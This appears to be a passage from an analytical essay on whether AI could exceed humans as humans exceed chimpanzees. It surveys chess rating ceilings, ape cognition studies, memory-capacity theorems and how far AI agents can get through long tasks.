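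The figure of 3600 is uncertain. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who models chess skill, wrote in *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012) that perfect play may rate as low as 3600. He reasoned that if Viswanathan Anand, then world champion with a rating of 2791, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating could never rise above 3500. (The formula above gives nearly 3600 because versions of the Elo system differ in how they treat very lopsided results.) Nobody knows whether Anand could have drawn those two games.

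Regan acknowledged in *Truth from Zero* (2017) that many people thought his estimate was low. He gives a range of 3500 to 4000 in his notes for a University at Buffalo seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He finds it plausible that Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, could score at least 25% against any possible opponent if it varied its moves a little. By the formula, a 25% score means a gap of about 190 points, so if he is right, perfect play is not far above the program.

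The best programs are rated above 3600 in 2026, but these ratings neither refute nor support a ceiling of 3600 on the human scale. The number depends heavily on the list. For Stockfish 18, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives 3612, while Pohl (2026) gives 3875. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives 3829 and 4093 in two variants that shuffle the starting pieces. The lists differ in their playing conditions and in where they fix their scales, and Pohl warns that engine ratings no longer correspond to human ones.

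The programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18. Pohl measures a gain of 94 points from version 16, released in 2023, to version 19. His games begin from openings chosen to reduce draws, and in his latest results White won 36.5% of them and Black 0.1%. The measured gain would be smaller with ordinary openings, because more games would be drawn.

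Vinding's comparison holds even if perfect play rates as high as 4000. The best human would then be about 1,100 points below perfect play, which is still only about half the distance from novice to champion. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent loses almost every game, even though that gap is small compared with the human range. Vinding also grants that chess is a limited game, and a domain without fixed rules may allow far more improvement over the best human.

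### How long AI takes to cross the human range

Chess programs took decades to cross the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program had a rating of about 800, and the best program's rating first passed the best human's in 2006. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997. Crossing times vary widely for other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that draughts programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and programs for StarCraft, a strategy video game, took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. Image classification programs took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level.

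More recent systems have quickly crossed much of the range in technical subjects. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* put groups of people on the same scale as AI models by treating each group as another test-taker. It estimates that the best models passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and experts in the relevant field in May 2025.

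Those dates depend on the choice of tests. The Lab left out eight of 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense and visual puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. With all 38 included, average humans came out as more capable than experts, because researchers had mostly given average humans easy tests and experts hard ones. Most human groups also had only two to four scores each.

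The Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaced the single scale with four. By the end of August 2026, models had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, including the top performers, whom they were earlier forecast to match in October 2027. The Lab cautions that these tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do research. On long practical computer tasks, models only roughly matched skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average humans but not experts, although four of the ten runs of the analysis still placed them behind average humans.

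Other surveys show the same unevenness. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis among the tasks where AI passed expert scores between 2023 and 2026, but finds that humans still learn from far fewer examples. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that AI scores on a test of everyday computer tasks rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human scores, while robots still failed at most household tasks.

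The recent crossings fit Yudkowsky's picture better than the chess record does, but calendar time is also an imperfect measure of distance, because it depends on how fast developers add computing power and improve their methods. In chess, computing power grew a millionfold over forty years, doubling every two years. If it had grown tenfold every year, the same increase would have taken six years, but the distance from novice to champion would have been no shorter.

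## How individual human and chimpanzee minds differ

Brain size and evolutionary time are only indirect measures of the cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees. Psychologists measure it more directly by giving individuals of both species the same problems. Their results bear mainly on premise 3 of the chimpanzee argument, which attributes humans' extra classes of strategy to a cognitive difference. Individual humans and chimpanzees differ on many tests, but researchers disagree about why. Some think humans have a special ability to learn from one another. Others think only humans can reason about relations between relations. Still others think humans simply store and process more information of every kind.

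### Sixteen tests for children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made what was then the broadest comparison. They tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. None of the subjects had seen the tests before. The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet started school or learned to read or do arithmetic.

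Each subject took 16 tests, which lasted three to five hours in total. In most of them, a human tester sat behind a table and the subject chose by putting a finger through a hole in a window or mesh. The results table gives the percentage of correct responses. The first ten tests are about the physical world, and the last six are about other individuals. "Theory of mind" means working out what others see, want or believe.

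| Group | Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Space | Follow a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Space | Follow a reward through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Space | Follow a reward when locations change | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
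| Causality | Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Causality | Find a reward from how it changes an object's appearance | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Causality | Get a distant reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Causality | Tell useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Solve a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Find a reward from the tester's cues | 84 | 63 | 65 |
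| Communication | Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Communication | Suit a gesture to the tester's attention | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Theory of mind | Follow the tester's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Theory of mind | Work out what the tester was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68%, and orangutans 59%. On the social tests, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that if humans just had more general intelligence, the children would have led by a similar margin on both kinds of test. They concluded that humans have evolved special skills for dealing with other people.

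This contrast is less clear than the averages make it look. The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tests only because they did so badly on the stick test, which had only one trial. Without it, they would have led by about 73% to 67%. About two-thirds of the gap on the social tests comes from the social learning test, which had three trials. Without it, the children's lead would have been 68% to 49%. Subjects could also succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tests but only a third of the social ones, and a test that anyone can pass half the time by luck is poor at detecting differences in ability.

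The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that human testers handicap apes, because the children were tested by their own species and the apes were not. Herrmann and colleagues had considered this problem. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, they found no evidence that apes did better with their own kind, and in a separate test of temperament the apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did. The chimpanzees also did well on physical tests given by the same testers, though this doesn't fully answer the objection, because in the social tests the apes had to interpret the tester's face and gestures. Dogs, which humans have bred to live with them, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, so skill at reading human cues is evidently not enough to produce human abilities.

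### What a child would be like alone

A two-year-old child who does as well as a ten-year-old chimpanzee at finding hidden food will soon be far ahead. Herrmann and colleagues explain this with the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that children start with better skills for learning from others, use them to absorb language, techniques and number systems, and think differently as a result. The researchers cite a study in which young children remembered locations much as great apes do, while older children followed the habits of their own culture. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

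In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) quote a version of the idea from Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, and Hannes Rakoczy. Tomasello and Rakoczy wrote that a child who somehow survived to adulthood alone on a desert island would differ from other great apes in cognitive skills "perhaps a little, but not very much". Nobody can ethically run the experiment, but imagining it helps separate the explanations. If they are right, most of what distinguishes adult human minds from those of other great apes comes from other people.

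Two of the test results suggest that children and chimpanzees may differ in more than social skill. The children did better than the chimpanzees on the three causality tests that required a judgment before acting. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children were also better than either ape species at holding back impulsive responses. In all three species, individuals with more self-control did better on the physical tests but not on the social ones.

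### Relations between relations

Penn and colleagues think the lone child would still have a very different mind from an ape's. They accept that apes learn a lot about relations they can perceive, such as which of two cups is bigger. But they deny that any animal except humans can compare two relations when the things in one look nothing like the things in the other. A young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. They argue that grammar, analogy, and reasoning about things nobody can see, such as forces and beliefs, depend on the same ability. If they are right, the social gap that Herrmann found is one result of a more general difference.

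Many animals pass tests that seem to refute this claim. In one common test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and must choose BB over CD. If it sees EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of the test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by choosing the pair with about as much variety as the pair it was shown.

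Their best evidence comes from a 2001 experiment by Fagot and colleagues, in which two baboons and two humans learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters reduced the sample to two icons, the humans did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when the two differed.

Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains this pattern. A display of *n* icons has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits if all the icons differ and zero if they are all the same, so sixteen different icons score 4 bits and two score only 1. An animal that judges variety will therefore find different icons much harder to tell from identical ones when there are two than when there are sixteen, but a person who checks whether the icons are the same will not.

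*Of apes & men* (Povinelli, 2004) describes experiments in which chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with one over her mouth. Two-year-old children gestured to the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees showed no preference. Povinelli concluded that chimpanzees form concepts only of what they can observe, such as a turn of the head, and not of seeing itself.

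Other researchers have since reported that apes can take another individual's visual perspective. Boesch (2020), in *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition*, argues that the seven captive chimpanzees in Povinelli's book *Folk Physics for Apes* lived in such unusual conditions that their results are weak evidence about the species. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might show more of it.

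Another reply to Penn and colleagues, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent break to extinction. All our closest relatives, such as *Homo erectus*, have died out, and a series of small steps looks like a leap when the intermediate species are missing. Extinction surely explains part of the break, but this doesn't contradict what Penn and colleagues say about living species. They too hold that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and they told their critics that their hypothesis was closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries.

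### More capacity of every kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that the key difference between human and ape minds is humans' greater information capacity, rather than social learning or relational reasoning. By this they mean that a human mind can store more information, and pass more between its parts, per unit of time. They think the other differences follow from this one, so they expect apes to have some success at every supposedly human skill, and humans to have an advantage even at simple tasks that involve no language, other people or analogies.

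Learning the odd-one-out rule is one such task. The subject sees three wooden objects and must tip over the one that differs from the other two to find food. The figures below show how many trials each group needed to reach 90% correct.

| Group | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged three to five | 203 |
| Children aged six | 96 |

Chimpanzees took about eleven times as many trials as the younger children, and cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans are unlikely to have evolved a special ability to learn about wooden blocks, so the difference must lie in general learning. People also learned faster on other simple tasks. They needed about 30 trials to learn to tell certain sequences apart, while macaques needed about 400. People can learn to recognise more than 2,500 pictures in about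 five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

Trial counts are a crude measure of capacity, though. A four-year-old who already knows the word "different" has less to learn in the odd-one-out problem, and Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that teaching accounts for part of the children's speed.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also use differences in mental capacity to explain the evidence for the rival theories. Social learning requires following a demonstration at somebody else's pace, so a mind with less capacity will miss more of it. The same reasoning would explain why apes can imitate short sequences but fail at longer ones. An analogy involves two relations and four things, and an ape may be unable to keep all four in mind. Children under five often fail tests of relations between relations as well, but do better if an adult gives them a word for the relation. Chimpanzees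 also improve if they have learned a plastic token for "same". Cantlon and Piantadosi think the word or token helps by packing a relation into a single item, which takes up less memory.

Penn and colleagues could fairly object to the matching tests that the tokens show only that chimpanzees can learn to label variety. But this objection doesn't explain why humans learn the odd-one-out rule so much faster than chimpanzees, since an animal could also solve that problem by picking the item that stands out.

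One weakness of the capacity theory, which Cantlon and Piantadosi admit, is that information capacity is hard to measure directly and may vary between kinds of task. Without an independent measurement, researchers can too easily attribute any failure to a lack of capacity. The number of neurons in the cortex is the most promising substitute, because it varies between species, is largely fixed before birth, and predicts performance on tests of self-control and of judging quantities. But nobody has shown how having two to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees would make humans learn eleven times faster.

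### Apes and language

Studies of ape language make the competing explanations easier to compare because they show what happens when an ape gets something close to a human upbringing. One project followed a child and a bonobo who both began learning spoken English and a keyboard of symbols at three months old. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Other apes with more than four years of language training have averaged about 1.6 words per utterance, while children reach three or four by age three.

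The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell a request to put some water in the coke from one to put some coke in the water, so he was using word order. He had trouble with longer requests, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that he struggled to keep several things in mind at once. Someone who believes in an inborn human grammar could say instead that he failed to treat "the peas and the sweet potatoes" as a single phrase. Either failure would have had much the same result, and evidence from one bonobo and one child can't show which explanation is right.

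The comparison counts more strongly against a purely social explanation, because this bonobo should have caught up if apes lacked only the company of people who taught them. Tomasello and his colleagues' theory that apes are born worse at learning from such company would explain why it didn't, but they would still need to explain what makes apes worse at it. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that an inborn interest in other people would mainly affect how often a child encounters useful information, and the child would still have to learn from it.

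### The memory test that a chimpanzee won

Popular accounts often say that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, which would contradict the idea that humans have more capacity of every kind. Working memory holds information for a few seconds while it is in use. The claim goes back to *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007), a study of six chimpanzees that had been taught to touch the numerals from 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the harder version of the task, five numerals appeared in random places for as little as 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in numerical order. Random guessing would succeed about once in 120 attempts.

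A young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 79% of the time at that speed, about as often as with longer exposures. Nine university students got much worse as the exposure became shorter, and Ayumu clearly beat them. His mother, Ai, did worse than the students.

But Ayumu had far more practice than the students. He did ten sessions of 50 trials, after earlier training with covered numerals, while each student did only one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people became as accurate as Ayumu with practice. *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013) cites another experiment, by Cook and Wilson, in which two trained people scored 93% and 97%. The evidence from tests with five numerals therefore no longer favours chimpanzees.

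Ayumu may still have an advantage with more numerals. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online, and about 170 people played it. Sixty-six of them came within five percentage points of Ayumu with five numerals, although the online version was easier because the numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. But researchers have reported chimpanzees succeeding 80% of the time with eight numerals, while the best online player succeeded only 18% of the time with nine. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that chimpanzees remain better, but half of their players did 24 trials or fewer, so the chimpanzees again had far more practice.

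Even if Ayumu did beat humans, that would not show that chimpanzees have better working memory in general. He may have a gift for taking in a scene at a glance, and working memory also involves using what one remembers. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews a range of experiments and estimates that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, against about seven for adult humans. It puts chimpanzees level with children of four or five. The size of this gap depends on the definition, since another well-known estimate, of how many items humans can hold at the centre of attention, is about four. *New study on chimpanzee working memory* (University of St Andrews, 2019) reports that a different task, which needed little training, showed chimpanzees to be similar to seven-year-olds. All of these estimates put adult humans ahead. If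 Ayumu's skill with eight numerals is real, though, human capacity is not greater in every respect, and Cantlon and Piantadosi would have to allow for exceptions.

### Ape studies of 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have found traces in apes of several more abilities that researchers once thought only humans had. The most impressive of these experiments concern belief revision. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees a clue that food was in one box, then a clue that it was in another. Some clues were strong, such as seeing the food, and others were weak, such as hearing it rattle. The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the second clue was stronger and keep their first choice when it was weaker.

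Chimpanzees could also handle clues that undermined earlier clues. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a trial in which a chimpanzee heard something move inside a box and expected an apple. When the experimenter took out a stone, the chimpanzee switched to the other box. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence as such. That conclusion would be a problem for Penn and colleagues, because evidence about evidence is close to a relation between relations. They might reply that a chimpanzee that sees a stone can simply stop expecting an apple, without thinking about what the noise had meant.

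*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) reports that when experimenters pretended to pour juice, Kanzi, the bonobo in Bostrom's talk, correctly pointed to where the imaginary juice was. An animal-cognition researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2026) called this some of the clearest experimental evidence that another species can represent something it knows is not there. The psychologist Paul Harris cautioned in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* (2026) that Kanzi had followed other people's pretence, whereas two-year-old children routinely invent their own.

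Kanzi died in March 2025, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026), and nobody has yet repeated the pretend-play test with apes that lack his long training with humans. Such apes may be hard to test. In another study of Kanzi, *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, researchers began training four other bonobos from his group but gave up on all of them in the time available. Kanzi was again the only subject in *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, which used his symbols to study what bonobo calls bring to mind. Alarm calls evoked both feelings and objects for him, but food calls did not. These experiments show what at least one bonobo could do after four decades among people, but they don't establish what bonobos normally do.

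Apes have done less well on tests of logical inference. In one test, experimenters hide two items of food, one in each of two pairs of cups, and show the subject what is in one cup. If that cup is empty, its partner must have food, so a logical subject would never switch to the other pair. If the cup has food, its partner must be empty, so the subject should always switch. A subject choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch about 66% of the time.

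In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees switched 52% of the time after seeing an empty cup and 85% after seeing food, which is better than chance but far from logical. The great apes in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* did worse, at 60% and 69%, and the chimpanzees among them did not show even this weak pattern. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, only one of 12 apes passed when first tested on whether they could infer that a partly hidden breadstick was broken. Small changes to the procedure helped a little, but the apes may have been learning a trick that required no inference.

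On balance, recent work favours continuity. Apes seem able to do simple versions of many things that humans do, which fits the capacity theory well, makes a sharp break less likely and strengthens premise 1. But the more alike the two kinds of mind are, the smaller the difference that premise 3 can use to explain the large gap in what they can conceive. A chimpanzee can weigh a rattle against a glimpse of food, but it is still nowhere near conceiving of a parliament's vote.

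### What follows for premise 3

If Herrmann and Tomasello are right, premise 3 is true only indirectly. The cognitive difference lets each child absorb what others know, but most of the new strategies come from that knowledge. Even with an excellent brain, a lone human would have few strategies that a chimpanzee lacked. To repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans, a new agent would need a much better way of gaining or sharing knowledge. Being somewhat better at solving problems by itself might not be enough.

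Penn and colleagues' account supports premise 3 most directly. A sale involves a buyer and a seller, and anyone can fill either role, so a mind that can't represent roles apart from the individuals who fill them can't conceive of selling a forest, even with teaching. But the account also treats the mental difference as one of kind, which makes premise 1 harder to defend. Penn and colleagues believe a new system for representing relations was added to an ape-like mind. They give no reason to think another such addition is possible above the human level, or that it would be small.

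Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory suits the chimpanzee argument best, because it explains differences in kind by a difference of degree in one quantity, capacity. A mind that can hold only three items cannot notice that ABAB repeats. If the theory is right, Premise 3 holds, and capacity could in principle keep growing. But capacity works by letting a mind learn more from what it encounters. A child alone on a desert island would have nobody to learn algebra from, however good their memory, and Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that human capacity grew in response to an increasingly demanding culture.

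## How a small gain in capacity can open new kinds of problem

If humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in information capacity, as Cantlon and Piantadosi believe, then an increase in capacity must somehow produce new kinds of ability. This could happen in at least three ways. A slightly larger memory can reveal patterns that a smaller one misses. A computer whose memory grows with its task can solve kinds of problem that a computer with fixed memory cannot. And a slightly more reliable agent can finish much longer plans. These mechanisms support the chimpanzee argument to different degrees because they make different kinds of strategy possible.

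### Patterns that need four items

A mind that can hold only three items misses the repetition in ABAB because it sees at most ABA, which contains no repeated pair. It also misses patterns in which one part sits inside another. Suppose one rule is to repeat AB, and another is to write some As followed by the same number of Bs. The shortest sequence from either rule is AB, so the two rules look the same to a mind that can hold only two or three items. With four items, the first gives ABAB and the second gives AABB. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that analogies, sentences with two subjects, and the rule that every number has a next number all need four items for similar reasons.

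They illustrate this with a computer model that looks for rules. Given the sequence abbabbabb, the model might find the program repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3). The inner "pair" makes bb, the outer one puts an a in front of it, and "repeat" writes the result three times. The model looks for the shortest description of its input, so a rule is only better than memorising the sequence if it is shorter than the sequence.

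A short sequence can take fewer symbols to memorise than to describe with a rule. If every operation, letter and number counts as one symbol, the program for abbabbabb has seven symbols and replaces nine letters. The program for abbabb would also have seven symbols but would replace only six letters, so memorising the letters takes fewer symbols. Even a rule as simple as repeat(a, 4) has three symbols, so the shortest sequence such a rule can shorten is aaaa. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared sequences with the shortest programs that would produce them, and found that rules began to help only when memory could hold more than four or five items.

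This gives a difference in kind, because a rule covers cases the learner has never seen. A learner that knows the rule behind abbabbabb can predict the next letter, which it could not do if it had only memorised those nine. The exact threshold depends on which operations the modellers built in, and no real animal is an ideal learner. But any model of this sort will have some threshold, because stating a rule always takes a few symbols.

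Children seem to go through something similar as they grow. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, they can represent a property of one thing (the sky is blue) at about age one, relations between two things at two, relations among three at five, and relations among four (a dog resembles a wolf in the way that a cat resembles a cougar) at eleven. This ability may also help children understand other minds. Among children aged three to five, skill with relations accounted for 80% of the age-related variation in scores on false-belief tests. The tests of relations did not involve beliefs. In one kind, children had to work out that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C.

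The evidence from children is suggestive, but vocabulary and general knowledge also grow between the ages of three and five and could raise both scores. The ages are also uncertain, since Cantlon and Piantadosi say elsewhere that children become able to use four-item rules between three and five.

If the theory is right, a chimpanzee finds some human strategies incomprehensible because the explanation will not fit in its memory. The chimpanzee argument works only if the same thing happens to humans. Few adults can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" on first hearing, and Cantlon and Piantadosi infer that some patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. But with pencil and paper, anyone can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. People can store the parts in writing instead of memory, and a word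 such as "aunt" saves them from thinking each time about a parent and that parent's sister.

A mind that could hold thirty items at once might notice patterns that no human would notice, and use them in strategies no human had conceived. If it wrote such a strategy down, humans could probably check it a few items at a time, as mathematicians check proofs that are too long to hold in mind. Humans could then comprehend the strategy even though they had not conceived it. This argument is weaker for a pattern in which every item depends on every other, because such a pattern has no parts that people can check separately. People also disagree about whether someone who has checked every line of a proof has understood it.

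### What more memory does for a computer

Computer scientists have proved that more memory can let a machine solve new kinds of problem, and Cantlon and Piantadosi use two of their theorems. In computer science, a *language* is any set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises a language if it can determine whether any string belongs to that set. A language is *regular* if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise it, however long the strings are.

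For example, the strings with an even number of As form a regular language, because a machine can recognise them by reading from left to right and storing only whether the number of As so far is even or odd. The strings made of some As followed by the same number of Bs do not form a regular language, because the machine must count the As, and their number has no upper limit. Counting a million As takes 20 bits of memory, and counting a billion takes 30.

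One of the theorems is that a machine can recognise only regular languages if its working memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the length of its input. The logarithm of *n* to base 2 is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write *n*, and log log *n* is the logarithm of that. It grows very slowly, from about 4.3 when *n* is a million to only about 8 when *n* is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

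If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, it can recognise only the regular languages, which are the ones a machine with fixed memory can recognise. Once its memory grows as fast as log log *n*, it can recognise some languages that are not regular. One consists of lists of every binary number of a given length, in order, such as 00, 01, 10, 11. The machine checks a list by comparing each entry with the next, one digit at a time, so it mainly has to remember which digit it has reached. In a list of length *n*, each entry has about log *n* digits, so remembering a position among them takes about log log *n* bits.

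The *space hierarchy theorem* applies more generally, to memory limits that grow at least as fast as log *n*. If one such limit grows faster than another, a machine with the larger limit can solve some problem that no machine with the smaller limit can. For example, a machine with *n*² memory cells can solve some problems that no machine with *n* cells can. For an input of 1,000 symbols, those limits are a million cells and a thousand cells.

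In the problem used for the proof, the input is a description of one of the smaller machines, and the correct answer is the opposite of what that machine would answer if given its own description. A machine with the larger limit has enough room to simulate the smaller one and reverse its answer. No smaller machine can solve the problem, because on its own description it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. Many other improvements to a computer do not let it solve any new problems. One example is adding a second memory tape to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

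Cantlon and Piantadosi write that the log log *n* result seems to establish a "quantum jump" in memory requirements. But both theorems are about memory that grows with the input, and a brain's memory does not grow when a problem gets longer. Strictly speaking, a human or chimpanzee brain by itself can recognise only regular languages. A machine with a fixed memory of *b* bits can count up to 2^*b* − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the number of As it can count, but the machine is still solving the same kind of problem. Experiments on whether animals can recognise non-regular patterns have had mixed results, partly because an animal can often pass by using a simpler trick.

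The theorems are more relevant to a person with a pencil, who can add paper as a problem grows. That person has already passed the log log *n* threshold. A smarter agent may have more memory, but people can also add memory by using more paper or computers. This is one reason some writers believe in universality, the claim that a mind past a certain point can in principle understand whatever any other mind can.

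A pencil does not extend a chimpanzee's memory, because the chimpanzee cannot follow rules for using what it has written. A small difference between brains might therefore determine whether a mind can use external memory at all. That would be a small cognitive step with enormous effects, but humans have already taken it. A smarter agent could still be faster, since working on paper is slow. It might finish in seconds a calculation that would take a person years, and people who could eventually understand its strategy might not have time to respond.

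### Plans that need every step to work

An agent can benefit from being more reliable even if it gains no new concepts. Suppose it succeeds at each step of a plan with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*, which is ½ when *n* = ln(½) / ln(*p*).

| Success at each step | Steps at which the odds are even | Chance of completing 200 steps |
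|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | about 69 | 13% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 82% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 98% |

A test of single steps would hardly distinguish an agent that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 99.9% right. But on a task that needs 200 correct steps in a row, the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can therefore make AI progress seem to be slowing even as models become able to complete much longer tasks.

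The chance of completing a long plan rises steeply but smoothly with *p*, and there is no value at which long plans suddenly become possible. When *p* is 99.5%, the 200-step plan has a 37% chance of success. When *p* is high, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of plan an agent can complete. An observer watching one particular plan may still see a sudden change if the agent attempts it only when the odds are good.

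### Measurements in language models

Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models could carry out a plan they were given. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models generally lasted more turns without a mistake, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of getting through 15.

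The models did worse than a constant *p* would predict, because their accuracy fell as they went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer wrong answers. Models made more mistakes on turn 100 when the record contained more errors, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem, and they could also do many more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones are more capable.

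METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses more realistic tasks and measures their length by how long they take a human. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Under this pattern, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

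Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found a somewhat larger gap, with 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

AI time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) added that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

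Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), citing a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. The analysis suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues, and that the decline is stronger for humans. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a time-horizon curve cannot establish such a decline, because tasks differ in difficulty.

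Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it will complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but the second hour looks much safer than the first because most of the attempts that survive the first hour are at easy tasks.

Repeated runs can help show how much tasks differ in difficulty, because the differences must be large if an agent passes some tasks every time and fails others every time. Using this method, Zhao finds evidence in one version of METR's data that the risk does not stay constant or fall during a task. In another version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

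In other experiments, *p*^*n* sometimes underestimates success and sometimes overestimates it. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of up to 20 linked software subtasks. GPT-5.5 completed about 95% of individual subtasks, so *p*^*n* predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the difference comes from the grading, since a model could pass a chain without completing every intermediate subtask. Failures also tended to cluster. A model that could handle the early subtasks in a simulated environment could usually handle the later ones.

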